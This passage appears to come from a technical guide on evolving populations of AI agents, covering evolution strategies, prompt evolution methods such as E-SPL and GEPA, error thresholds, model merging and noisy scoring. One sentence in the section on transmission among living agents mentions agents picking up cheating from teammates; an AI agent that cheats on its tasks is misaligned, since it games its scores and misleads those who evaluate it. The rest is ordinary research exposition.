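Short-lived agents did much worse when they shared a population with long-lived ones. An agent that lives half as long comes up for replacement twice as often, so it needs twice the fitness, as this model measures it, to hold its share. Getting the benefits of fast turnover therefore usually requires imposing short lives on the whole population.

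### When learning evolves and when fixed preferences do

Change between generations does not always favour learning. Suppose an animal has to choose between two foods, one of which is better in 70 per cent of lifetimes. An animal with a fixed preference for that food is right 70 per cent of the time. A learner that relies on an early taste of the food is right only as often as the taste indicates the better choice. Learning is therefore better than the fixed preference if the taste is right 90 per cent of the time, but worse if it is right 60 per cent of the time.

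Experiments with fruit flies support this reasoning. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, exposed populations of flies to quinine, a bitter chemical, paired with either a colour or a smell. The colour was a reliable warning in some populations, and the smell was in others. After 40 generations, the flies had become better at learning from whichever cue had been reliable for their ancestors. In an earlier 30-generation experiment, the same researchers varied both the reliability of experience and how often the same choice was best. Some combinations favoured learning, while others selected against it.

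The same test can help decide what to write into a language model's prompt. A file format that is always the same belongs in the prompt, but if customers want different formats and their first message shows which, the agent can work it out. Many behaviours are partly inherited and partly learned. Mery and Kawecki (2004) point out in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference* that treating these behaviours as only one or the other ignores how the two parts may affect each other's evolution.

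### Evolution strategies

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers usually train networks with gradient methods, which calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error or reward. An *evolution strategy* instead tests many altered copies of the network, none of which learns anything. One round of the version that Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, studied works as follows:

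1. Make *N* copies of the current network, the parent.
2. Add a small random number to every weight of every copy. The standard deviation of these numbers, σ, sets the size of the changes.
3. Test each copy on the task and record its score.
4. Subtract the average score of the copies from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. Copies that did better than average now have positive scores, and the others have negative ones.
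5. Multiply each copy's random changes by its adjusted score and average the results over all copies. Add this average to the parent's weights, scaled by a step size.
6. Discard the copies and start again from the new parent.

In symbols, the new weights are

θ′ = θ + (α/*N*) Σ*Z*ᵢεᵢ

where θ stands for the parent's weights, α for the step size, *Z*ᵢ for the adjusted score of copy *i* and εᵢ for its random changes before multiplication by σ. No copy becomes the next parent. The parent moves towards the changes found in the better copies and away from those found in the worse ones, so even a bad copy contributes information.

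Evolution strategies usually need more samples than gradient methods. Lorenc and Neruda (2025) explain in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* that a copy has to play at least one whole game to get a score, and that a gradient method can extract more information from the same game. A copy that makes 1,000 moves gets a single score, which doesn't show which moves or weights were responsible. However, many computers can test copies at the same time with little communication between them. Lorenc and Neruda used 300 worker processes for each run. Evolution strategies also work when part of the system has no gradient, for example because it makes all-or-nothing choices.

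Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use the method to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights, a size many researchers had believed it could not handle. They needed only 30 copies per round, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used thousands.

Selection is useful when a score depends on several separate outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models to judge their own knowledge, using a reward that compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to a separate question about what it knows. Standard gradient training treats the two as independent inputs and can't calculate a gradient across them. An evolution strategy can use this reward because it needs only the final score.

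### How a parent can improve when every variant is worse

Dailey and colleagues used this method to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles and the number puzzle Countdown. Each training run had 500 rounds, with 30 copies per round and a fixed set of 800 problems. At first, some copies did better than the parent. Partway through, the share that did better fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model and with an image classifier that had only 60,000 weights.

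In a network with billions of weights, the random changes move all the copies almost equally far from the parent, so the disturbance lowers their scores by nearly the same amount. The remaining differences between their scores still show which changes helped, and averaging cancels most of the harm.

The effect can be roughly calculated from the researchers' settings, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. If the disturbance lowers each copy's score by 10 points, and the useful or harmful part of its changes typically adds or subtracts about 1 point, the copies mostly score between 8 and 12 points below the parent. Averaging 30 sets of changes moves the parent only about one-eleventh as far as each copy moved. If the loss from the disturbance grows with the square of the distance, it falls from 10 points to about 0.08. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, which has no noise in the scores,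 the useful part of the update adds about 0.5 points. The parent therefore gains about 0.4 points, even though the best copy scored roughly 8 points below it.

Making the random changes smaller produced copies that beat the parent, but training was much slower. Small changes lead to small differences in score, which are hard to tell from noise. Dailey and colleagues also tried using only the best of the 30 copies, scaling its changes down to the size of a normal update. The parent still improved, but less than when all 30 copies contributed.

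Cognizant AI Lab's *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026) concludes that rejecting every candidate worse than its parent may discard useful information. This applies to strategies made of numbers, which can be averaged. Prompt evolution still depends on finding individual prompts that work well, because there is no equivalent way to average written prompts.

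### Evolving prompts, training weights or doing both

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, compared evolving a language model's system prompt with training its weights. Their method, E-SPL, does both at once. In each round, the model answers every problem five times under each of three prompts. The method ranks the prompts by their results and updates a running rating of each. A fixed reference model then edits the best prompt based on its successes and failures, and the edited version joins the population. Reinforcement learning on the same answers trains the model's weights, making answers with higher rewards more likely.

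The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The first three tests use mathematics problems and DeepSeek-v3.1, while the search test uses the smaller gpt-oss-120b. A dash means that Zhang and colleagues give no figure.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6 | 39.3 | 36.5 | – |
| Editing a single prompt | – | 47.0 | 39.1 | – |
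| Evolving prompts | 57.3 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Training weights | 56.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Training weights with three times as many answers | – | 50.5 | 39.2 | – |
| Evolving prompts, then training weights | 58.1 | – | – | – |
| Doing both together | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 48.6 |

Evolving prompts and training together gave the best result on every test. Evolving prompts alone led to fast early progress that then levelled off. It did about as well as training alone on mathematics but much worse on search. The combined method took about 20 per cent more time per round than training alone, mostly because training had to wait while the reference model edited prompts.

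Selection among prompts accounts for only a small part of these gains. Repeatedly editing one prompt, without a population, raised the HMMT score by 7.7 points and the BeyondAIME score by 2.6. Keeping a population and choosing among its prompts added another 1.6 and 0.9 points. Most of the improvement from prompts therefore came from edits by a model that studied earlier mistakes, a process closer to inherited learning than to blind mutation.

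Some of the differences are also too small to rely on, because most results come from single runs. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point advantage of doing both together over doing one after the other is less than one problem. The BeyondAIME result is firmer because the combined method averaged 44.8 per cent over three runs, well above every alternative.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

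*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare selection alone with two processes that also change what agents pass on. Each agent chooses between actions A and B, with an inherited probability of choosing A. In each generation, only one action lets agents reproduce, and it is the same action for all of them. If A works in 60 per cent of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60 per cent of its agents choose A. A lineage that always chose A would die out the first time B was needed.

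At the start, the chance that A works rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent. One agent in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still choose A 40 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations pass before the population's loss of growth falls to 1 per cent of its initial value.

- Under Darwinian adaptation, inherited behaviour stays fixed and only selection operates. This takes about 145 generations.
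- Under Lamarckian adaptation, agents also learn and pass on the result, which closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation. This takes about 22 generations.
- Under agent-directed adaptation, agents also create variants of their behaviour, and an evaluator picks the best one before learning begins. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it. This takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

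Selection alone is slow here mainly because the right behaviour is so rare at first. Its ratio to the old behaviour grows by about 8 per cent per generation on average, so it takes about 114 generations to reach half of the population. Learners don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread.

The size of the difference depends on assumptions that favour learning. The model has no mutation, so selection can't produce anything new. Learning and variants always move behaviour in the right direction, and the evaluator always recognises the best variant. The comparison also measures speed in generations, ignoring the resources used for learning and testing. With these numbers, Lamarckian adaptation has a faster long-run rate than selection alone only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation.

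Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose it favours choosing A 55 per cent of the time when 60 per cent is best. The learning lineage then settles at 55 per cent, and testing more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection can still correct the mistake, because the lineage that started with the right behaviour keeps it and reproduces slightly faster. But its advantage is now only about 0.5 per cent per generation, so if it starts as one agent in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to make up half the population. In a population that people manage, even this slow correction happens only if they choose which agents to copy by actual results rather than by the evaluator's score.

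## Deciding what is inherited and how it varies

The designer of a managed population chooses what offspring inherit from their parents, such as a neural network's weights, a program, a system prompt or the notes an agent has built up. Computers can copy any of these exactly, so most variation comes from changes the designer adds to the copies. The options differ in how large those changes usually are and whether people can read the result.

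| What offspring inherit | Fidelity of the copy | Can people read it? | Typical mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact, unless the offspring only trains on the parent's answers | No | A small random change to every number |
| Code | Exact | Yes, with effort | Anything from one new value to a rewritten function; a random edit can stop the program from running |
| System prompt | Exact | Yes | A reworded or added instruction, or a complete rewrite |
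| Accumulated notes | Exact, until someone shortens them | Yes, while they are short | New entries, deletions and summaries |

Notes hold what an agent learned during its lifetime, so passing them on brings individual learning into the process. A designer can instead pass on the rules for keeping notes. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) evolves a program that decides what an agent stores in memory and what it retrieves. A language model rewrites this program, and a quick test checks each new version before the full evaluation. If a version fails, a repair model gets a few attempts to fix it, and the system discards it if it still fails. The quick test saves trials by catching versions that break, but it misses versions that run but work badly.

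Training a new model on its parent's answers passes on skills much less faithfully than copying the weights, because a finite sample of answers can miss rare skills. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that in a simple model of such training, skills disappear exactly as gene variants do under genetic drift. Adding *m* verified real examples in each generation keeps about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the original diversity, so one example keeps about two-thirds and ten keep about 95 per cent. This fraction doesn't depend on how many of the parent's answers the training set contains, as long as they far outnumber the real examples. Protecting a particular rare skill takes more real examples. If the skill appears in one real example in 10,000, adding 10,000 new examples per generation gives only a 63 per cent chance of including it each time.

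### Prompts made of separate parts

Inheritance is easiest to follow when a strategy consists of separate parts. In *Evolutionary System-Prompt Optimization for LLM Agents in Competitive Market Simulations*, Zaroual, Carucci and colleagues assembled prompts for simulated firms from short instructions, constraints and facts. Each firm inherited a list of switches that turned these parts on or off. Eight parts allow 256 prompts, and 14 allow 16,384. The firms chose prices and product quality and competed for the same customers, and their total profit determined which lists reproduced.

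The 14-part version included neutral and harmful instructions. The harmful ones vanished quickly. The neutral ones drifted for a while, then disappeared as the population converged on the best prompt. Selection doesn't directly remove parts that have no effect on profit, so the most successful lineage may have happened to lack these parts, or they may have been slightly harmful after all.

Convergence became less stable at a higher sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. In terms of the breeder's equation, random decisions make a firm's profit depend more on luck and so make profit less heritable. The evolved firms earned more than firms with unoptimised prompts and more than rule-based competitors. Zaroual and colleagues report these results in a short abstract, without giving effect sizes.

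### The error threshold

Mutation can damage good strategies, and above a certain rate the best one loses copies faster than selection can replace them. Manfred Eigen discovered this limit, the *error threshold*, in 1971 while studying molecules that copy themselves.

Suppose the best strategy has *L* parts and loses its advantage if any of them changes. Copying changes each part independently with probability *u*, so a copy has no changes with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. For every offspring that another strategy leaves, the best strategy leaves *s*. If *x* is its current share of the population, and mutations never recreate it by luck, its share in the next generation is

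*x*′ = *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* *x* / (*sx* + 1 − *x*)

When the strategy is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so its share is multiplied by *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* in each generation. The denominator is never below 1, so if this number is 1 or less, the share shrinks whatever its current size. The best strategy therefore persists only if

*s*(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1

The error rate per part has to stay below roughly (ln *s*)/*L*, which is about 2 per cent for *s* = 1.5 and *L* = 20. For a strategy with 200 essential parts and the same advantage, the limit is only about 0.2 per cent. A larger advantage raises the limit slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of *s*. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) gives an example in which the best sequence of 20 parts reproduces five times as fast as the others, but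 the limit is only 7.7 per cent.

The best strategy's share of the population starts to fall well before the error rate reaches the threshold. Setting *x*′ equal to *x* gives the share at which it settles, (*s*(1 − *u*)^*L* − 1)/(*s* − 1). With *s* = 1.5 and *L* = 20, this is 94 per cent at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, 45 per cent at 1 per cent, and 0.3 per cent at 2 per cent. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) compare this decline to walking from mountains down to a plain. They also distinguish losing the best strategy from extinction, which happens when no type can replace itself. An operator who fills every vacancy prevents extinction but can still lose the best strategy.

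A language model that rewrites a whole prompt has no fixed error rate per part, but the same reasoning applies if (1 − *u*)^*L* is replaced by the fraction of rewrites that keep the parent's advantage. With *s* = 1.5, that fraction must exceed two-thirds.

*The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection* (Cerf, 2014) proves a version of the threshold for genetic algorithms, programs that evolve strings of zeros and ones. These programs often choose a parent by tournament, drawing *t* strings at random and copying the best. The advantage *s* of the best string is then *t*. With tournaments of two strings, each with 20 parts, the limit on the mutation rate is 3.4 per cent. Cerf recommends a rate only slightly below the threshold, because a lower rate slows the search for better strings. The proofs concern very large populations, and Cerf warns that their relevance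 to practical problems is uncertain. But Gabriela Ochoa had found error thresholds in experiments on a wide range of problems, and *Critical control of a genetic algorithm* (2010) reports her conclusion that the best mutation rate is related to the threshold.

A mutation rate can also be too low. *Genetic Algorithms in Time-Dependent Environments* describes a second threshold for tasks whose best solution keeps moving. Below this rate, the population changes too slowly to follow the solution.

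### Noticing that a run has crossed the threshold

Tejero and colleagues list several changes that can accompany the crossing. The best strategy disappears, the population starts to wander among the other strategies, and the average distance from the best strategy jumps. For a strategy of 20 on/off parts, that distance is the number of switches that differ, and it approaches ten when the population becomes random. An operator can watch for these signs by storing the best strategy found so far and recording three things in every generation:

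- how many agents still carry it unchanged;
- how many parts of the average agent's strategy differ from it;
- how many unchanged copies each of its carriers leaves, compared with the average number of offspring in the population.

The last of these gives the most direct evidence if the ratio is below 1 while the strategy is still rare, because that ratio estimates *s*(1 − *u*)^*L*. The operator can also put several copies of the stored strategy back into the population, once at the current mutation rate and once at a lower one. If the strategy spreads only at the lower rate, mutation was the problem. If it no longer scores well, the task has probably changed.

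Losing a new strategy once proves little, because even the best strategy can die out by chance. At an error rate of 1 per cent, an agent with the best strategy in the example leaves 1.23 unchanged copies on average while the strategy is rare. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, a strategy that starts with a single agent still dies out about 65 per cent of the time. Keeping the best agent unchanged in every generation, called *elitism*, prevents this loss but doesn't remove the threshold. When the error rate is above the threshold, the protected agent survives, but most of its descendants lose what made it good.

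Selection continues above the threshold, but it favours strategies that tolerate errors, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". Suppose a simpler strategy has an advantage of only 1.2 but has five essential parts. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it leaves 1.14 unchanged copies for every 1.23 of the better strategy. At 2 per cent, it leaves 1.08 for every 1.00, so it outcompetes the better strategy. A population that settles on short, crude strategies may therefore be mutating too much.

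The size of mutations can itself evolve. In *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, Frans and Witkowski (2021) gave each simulated agent two inherited numbers. One was its fitness, and the other set how far its offspring's fitness could differ from its own. The second number did not affect the agent's own fitness, but it rose steadily in a population with many lineages, because agents with more varied offspring produced more of the fittest ones. When only the single best agent reproduced in each generation, the number showed no clear trend. Fitness in this simulation could rise without limit, so large mutations remained useful, but they would not for a strategy that is already close to the best possible.

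### Blind and directed mutation

Mutation is *blind* if the results of earlier trials don't influence which changes occur. Pilgrim and colleagues used blind mutation in their simulated markets, where agents inherited only a system prompt. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a parent's prompt and the instruction "Rewrite the following system prompt with variation." The model could add, remove or reframe anything, but it had no information about scores or what the market rewarded.

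Even a blind rewrite by a language model is more likely than a random change to produce a sensible prompt or program, and this can help. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) evolves mathematical formulas to fit data. Swapping the language model's rewrites for random replacement of part of a formula lowered accuracy, averaged over five runs, on both datasets tested.

The same knowledge can narrow the search. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models mutate small programs in chains of 300 successive mutations, accepting every valid change so that selection played no part. They counted how many different structures appeared, ignoring details such as whether an agent turned left or right. The median chain had about 10 structures, while random replacement of program parts produced about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

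The wording of the prompt made a large difference. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures, and a prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept one structure throughout, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once. They couldn't predict from the wording which prompts would keep producing new structures, so they suggest running a chain without selection before choosing a prompt.

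*Directed* mutation uses evidence about why a strategy failed. One well-known method comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, and works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from those that do best on at least one validation problem. Prompts that lead on more problems have a higher chance.
2. Run it on a few training tasks and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any feedback, such as error messages.
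3. Show these records to a language model and ask for a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks, and discard it unless it scores higher than its parent.
5. Test the survivors on the full validation set and add them to the population.

Across six tasks, this did 6 per cent better on average than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and used up to 35 times fewer trials. An error message can show which instruction to change, whereas a blind process gets only a score from each trial. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) lists other systems, some of which show the rewriting model earlier solutions with their scores, while others give it written reflections on past attempts.

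Some researchers call this kind of written feedback a "textual gradient", after the gradients used to train neural networks. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that the methods often improve performance but that the analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave.

One parent's failures may not be enough to show what went wrong. Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, studied agents that answer questions about payment processing, where the rules for fees are spread over documents and data. GEPA improved the agent's instructions but left it with a tool that calculated one fee at a time. The agent called the tool 26 times for 26 transactions, added up the results itself and got 19.51 instead of 19.36. Yoo and colleagues instead gave the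 rewriting to a coding agent that could search the records of all earlier versions and test an idea on live data before proposing a change. In one step, the coding agent worked out how the fees combined and built a tool to calculate them together, which raised the number of correct training answers from 28 to 95 out of 300.

The final version correctly answered 92.8 per cent of 125 hard questions held back for evaluation, compared with 30.4 per cent for GEPA. Another method whose rewriter could test its own changes reached 78.4 per cent, so much of the advantage over GEPA probably comes from letting the rewriter test its changes.

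Directed mutation reintroduces learning even if no agent in the population changes during its life, because the rewriter learns from the agents' experience. A rewriter with access to the whole history can also give an offspring lessons from agents that were not its ancestors. Sometimes the failing agent is the rewriter, as in simulated markets where bankrupt agents rewrite their own prompts. When the rewriter produces most of the improvement, selection may contribute little, as in the E-SPL experiments described earlier.

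The rewriter's habits also introduce mutation bias. A model that tends to write long, careful instructions will tend to lengthen prompts whether or not length helps, and a neutral control can measure this bias. The speed of directed mutation usually justifies accepting the bias when the goal is only a better prompt, but a study of what selection can do should keep the rewriter blind to results.

### Recombination

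Recombination, the mixing of parts from two or more parents, can bring together useful changes that arose in different lineages. Without it, two lineages that each have one useful change compete, and the winning lineage can gain the other change only if it arises there by mutation. Geneticists call this advantage the Fisher–Muller effect.

Recombination helps by making offspring more varied, though it doesn't raise their average quality. Suppose two parents each have 15 good parts out of 20, and their five faults are in different places. If an offspring takes each part from either parent at random, it will also have 15 good parts on average. About 5 per cent of offspring will have at least 18, so 20 offspring have a two-thirds chance of including at least one that good. To benefit, the designer has to produce several offspring and select among them.

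The example assumes that each part works equally well in any combination. If parts depend on one another, mixing two good strategies can produce one worse than either. Recombination also lowers the error threshold. Cerf's formula multiplies *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* by the fraction of offspring made without mixing. If 30 per cent of offspring are mixed, the highest tolerable error rate in the tournament example falls from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent.

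### Gilestro's tests on combined models

Developers often combine neural networks by averaging their weights. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin in 1867 that blending would dilute a rare useful trait at every mating.

In Gilestro's simplified model, an offspring trains on a sample of its parents' combined output. With *N* parents, a rare skill is about *N* times as likely to be present in the mixture, but when only one parent has it, it is also *N* times rarer there. These effects cancel, so the skill is no more likely to survive than with a single parent chosen at random. If the offspring instead inherits each skill at the level of the parent best at it, every extra parent helps. For example, if each parent independently has a 30 per cent chance of having the skill, the chance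 that at least one of three parents has it is 66 per cent. This method requires a reliable test of which parent is best at each skill.

Gilestro then trained language models to specialise in list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. On hard tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model made by averaging the specialists answered 41 per cent of questions correctly, the same as the best specialist. Keeping all three specialists and sending each question to the right one gave 50 per cent. On easier tasks, merged models reached 87 per cent, against 81 per cent for the best specialist. Averaging therefore loses the benefit of several parents mainly when each has a skill that dilution can destroy. Sending questions to separate specialists avoids dilution, but it doesn't produce a single offspring with all their skills.

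Merging failed most clearly when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, such as opposite ways to sort a list when the question doesn't give a direction. When the conflict was complete, merged models scored between 2 and 16 per cent on the disputed questions, while their parents scored 23 to 25 per cent. Long separate training on different tasks did not cause this harm. Across 39 pairs of models, the damage from merging had a moderate correlation with how often the parents disagreed on the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.45), but no detectable relationship with the distance between their weights. Asking both parents the same questions is therefore an easy test to run before merging them.

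Repeated merging was riskier. In another experiment, three lineages each learned one new skill per generation and passed it on, which makes this a test of Lamarckian inheritance and not of selection alone. Their accuracy after six generations depended on how they merged:

| Rule for merging | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 79% |
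| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |

Merging whenever it helped gave an early lead, but the lead disappeared by the end because every lineage eventually learned every skill. Gilestro recommends making several candidate merges and keeping the best. This method did better on hard tasks than a mixture fixed in advance.

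### Transmission between generations and among living agents

Older research with simulated agents compared inheritance from parents with copying among living agents. In Acerbi and Parisi (2006), only the best 5 per cent of agents could teach others. Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2022), in *Knowledge Transmission and Improvement Across Generations do Not Need Strong Selection*, tested whether such strict selection was necessary.

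The 40 agents had to choose the right one of six decisions for each kind of object. Half of the population was new in each period, and the newcomers learned from examples that their two parents had labelled, sometimes wrongly. Agents then met in pairs and compared decisions. When they disagreed, their past rewards determined which one adopted the other's decision.

When agents could not learn from these meetings, choosing parents at random brought no improvement. Choosing them in proportion to their income raised final accuracy by about 12 percentage points over random choice, and using only the two richest agents raised it by about 17. When agents did learn from meetings, the way parents were chosen made no detectable difference. Selection still operated, because rewards influenced whose knowledge spread, but it acted on individual decisions instead of on whole agents.

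How faithfully children should inherit their parents' knowledge depended on how long agents lived. With the shortest lives, accuracy was 82 per cent if parents labelled every kind of object for their children and 63 per cent if children started with random knowledge. With lives four times as long, the random start did better, reaching 95 per cent compared with 86 per cent for complete labelling. Long-lived agents had time to recover good knowledge from others, and the random start provided useful variation. A single generation that lived through the whole experiment reached only 81 to 86 per cent, because its members stopped changing once they agreed, even on wrong answers.

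These results suggest that when short-lived agents can't copy one another, inheritance should be faithful and parents should be chosen carefully. Both matter less when living agents can copy one another, but bad habits can then spread within a generation, including cheating learned from teammates.

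## Scoring short-lived agents and setting the size and turnover of the population

Copying agents faithfully does little good if they are the wrong agents, and a short life gives little evidence of which agents are better. Suppose one agent succeeds at 60 per cent of tasks and another at 50 per cent. If each attempts ten tasks, the worse agent scores higher 25 per cent of the time and the two tie 16 per cent of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the worse agent wins about 33 per cent of the time. With 100 tasks each, it wins about 8 per cent of the time.

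These figures come from comparing the better agent's expected lead with the size of chance fluctuations. Over *n* tasks, the expected lead is 0.1*n*. The variance of a single attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, which gives 0.24 for the better agent and 0.25 for the worse one. Variances add up, so the lead has a variance of 0.49*n* and a standard deviation of 0.7√*n*. The expected lead, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

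0.1*n* / 0.7√*n* = √*n*/7

This is 0.45 for ten tasks and 1.43 for 100. A normally distributed value falls at least that far below its mean 33 per cent of the time in the first case and 8 per cent in the second. Reducing the risk of error to 1 per cent takes about 265 tasks per agent. If the gap between the agents were half as large, it would take about four times as many.

Luck matters even more when an experimenter picks the best of many agents. Suppose twenty agents each attempt ten tasks, and all succeed at 50 per cent of tasks. The best score averages about 7.9. A single agent has a 56/1,024, or 5.5 per cent, chance of scoring 8 or more, so the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰, or 68 per cent. The best score is almost certain to be at least 6, and has a 98 per cent chance of being at least 7, a 19 per cent chance of being at least 9, and a 2 per cent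 chance of being 10. Adding the chances of reaching each score from 1 to 10 gives the average, 6 + 0.98 + 0.68 + 0.19 + 0.02 = 7.87.

On its next ten tasks, the winner will succeed five times on average. Statisticians call this drop the *winner's curse*. It also occurs when the agents' true success rates differ. If those rates vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, an agent that scores 8 out of 10 has an expected true rate of only 53 per cent.

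*Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes this problem in a search that evolved ways of combining small language models to write code. Each generation used 25 problems, so solving one more by luck added 4 percentage points to a score. Averaging five runs lowered scores by 5 to 7 per cent. The combination that scored best on retesting did not come from the run with the highest search score.

A drop on retesting can have other causes too. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used two methods to search for reward rules for learning agents, then retested three finalists from each with more runs. All three finalists from CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, scored lower. The highest score during that search was 0.707, but the best finalist scored 0.596 on retesting. All three finalists from random search scored higher, which the winner's curse cannot explain. The retests used different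 random starting conditions, which may also have shifted the scores.

### Testing few agents well or many briefly

More trials per agent make scores more reliable but leave fewer attempts for testing other agents. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 attempts to spend and will copy only the agent with the best score. True success rates again vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the breeder's equation, the expected gain is the heritability of the score multiplied by the winner's lead over the average score.

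| Agents | Attempts per agent | Heritability of score | Winner's lead in score (points) | Expected gain in true success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.092 | 38.9 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.336 | 16.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.503 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.669 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.835 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

With 1,000 agents, about half succeed at their only attempt, so the choice among them is nearly random. With two agents, the scores are reliable, but there are only two to choose from. The best compromise here is 10 to 20 agents. If true success rates varied more, shorter tests would be enough to find the good agents, and it would be better to test more agents.

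An experimenter can test many agents briefly and spend the remaining trials on the leaders. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018), Qian, Bian and colleagues constructed a problem in which such adaptive testing works but neither a fixed number of repeats nor a larger population does. They also proved that, on another problem, increasing the number of repeats per candidate first makes the search much faster and then makes it extremely slow again. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) studied a puzzle in which the score is the number of ones in a string, plus noise. Repeated tests saved no effort for strings of up to ten positions, but the best number of repeats grew as the strings got longer.

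### Giving all agents the same tasks

Scores also vary because some agents get easier tasks than others. Giving every agent the same tasks removes this source of luck. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The better agent solves 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones, and the worse agent solves 80 and 20 per cent, so their overall rates are still 60 and 50 per cent. If each agent gets its own random set of 100 tasks, the worse one wins about 8 per cent of the time, as before. If both get the same 100 tasks, it wins about 4 per cent of the time.

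If the tasks never change, the population may adapt to those particular tasks, and only a test on held-out tasks would show this. One solution is to give all agents in a generation the same tasks but draw new ones for the next generation. Parents that stay in the population then need retesting, because their old scores came from different tasks.

### Retesting parents

A parent that keeps a lucky score can block better newcomers. If an agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent scored 8 out of 10, a newcomer with a true rate of 60 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of beating that score in ten tasks. Retesting the parent usually gives it a lower score.

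But retesting can also do harm, as Antipov and Doerr (2024) showed in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*. They studied a search with one parent, which is replaced by any offspring that scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero in a string of *n* positions, and noise sometimes flips one position during a test. Earlier work had shown that if the search retests the parent for every comparison, it stays efficient only when noise affects a fraction of tests on the order of (log *n*)/*n*² or less. If the parent keeps its first score, the search stays efficient when noise affects any fixed fraction *q* < 1 of tests. It then takes at most about (1 + *q*)*n*²/(1 − *q*)² rounds on average, or 18,750 for 100 positions with noise in a fifth of the tests.

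Retesting does so much damage because a much worse offspring can replace a good parent after one unlucky result. A falsely high score causes less trouble in this puzzle, because an offspring that truly reaches that score will eventually replace the parent. Noise also rarely raises the score, since it must flip the first zero to do so, while flipping any of the leading ones lowers the score. On ordinary pass-or-fail tasks, good luck can be as common as bad luck, so falsely high scores are a greater danger than in the puzzle. A sensible compromise is to add new results to a parent's running average instead of replacing the old score.

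A population can also retest a strategy without retesting any agent, because several agents may carry the same strategy. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) shows that a moderate number of offspring per round can make a search very robust to noise without slowing it down. However, *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) points out that having more offspring increases the chance that a worse one gets a lucky score and replaces its parent.

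### The chance that a strategy takes over

Even a strategy with a real advantage can disappear by chance while few agents carry it. The *Moran process* is a standard model for calculating this risk. At each step, one of *N* agents makes a copy of itself, and agents with higher fitness are proportionally more likely to do so. The copy replaces another agent picked at random. If one agent has a new strategy with fitness *r*, and all the others have a fitness of 1, the chance that the new strategy takes over the whole population is

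ρ = (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*^*N*)

When *r* is 1, the chance is 1/*N*, because one of *N* equally good lineages eventually takes over and each is equally likely to do so.

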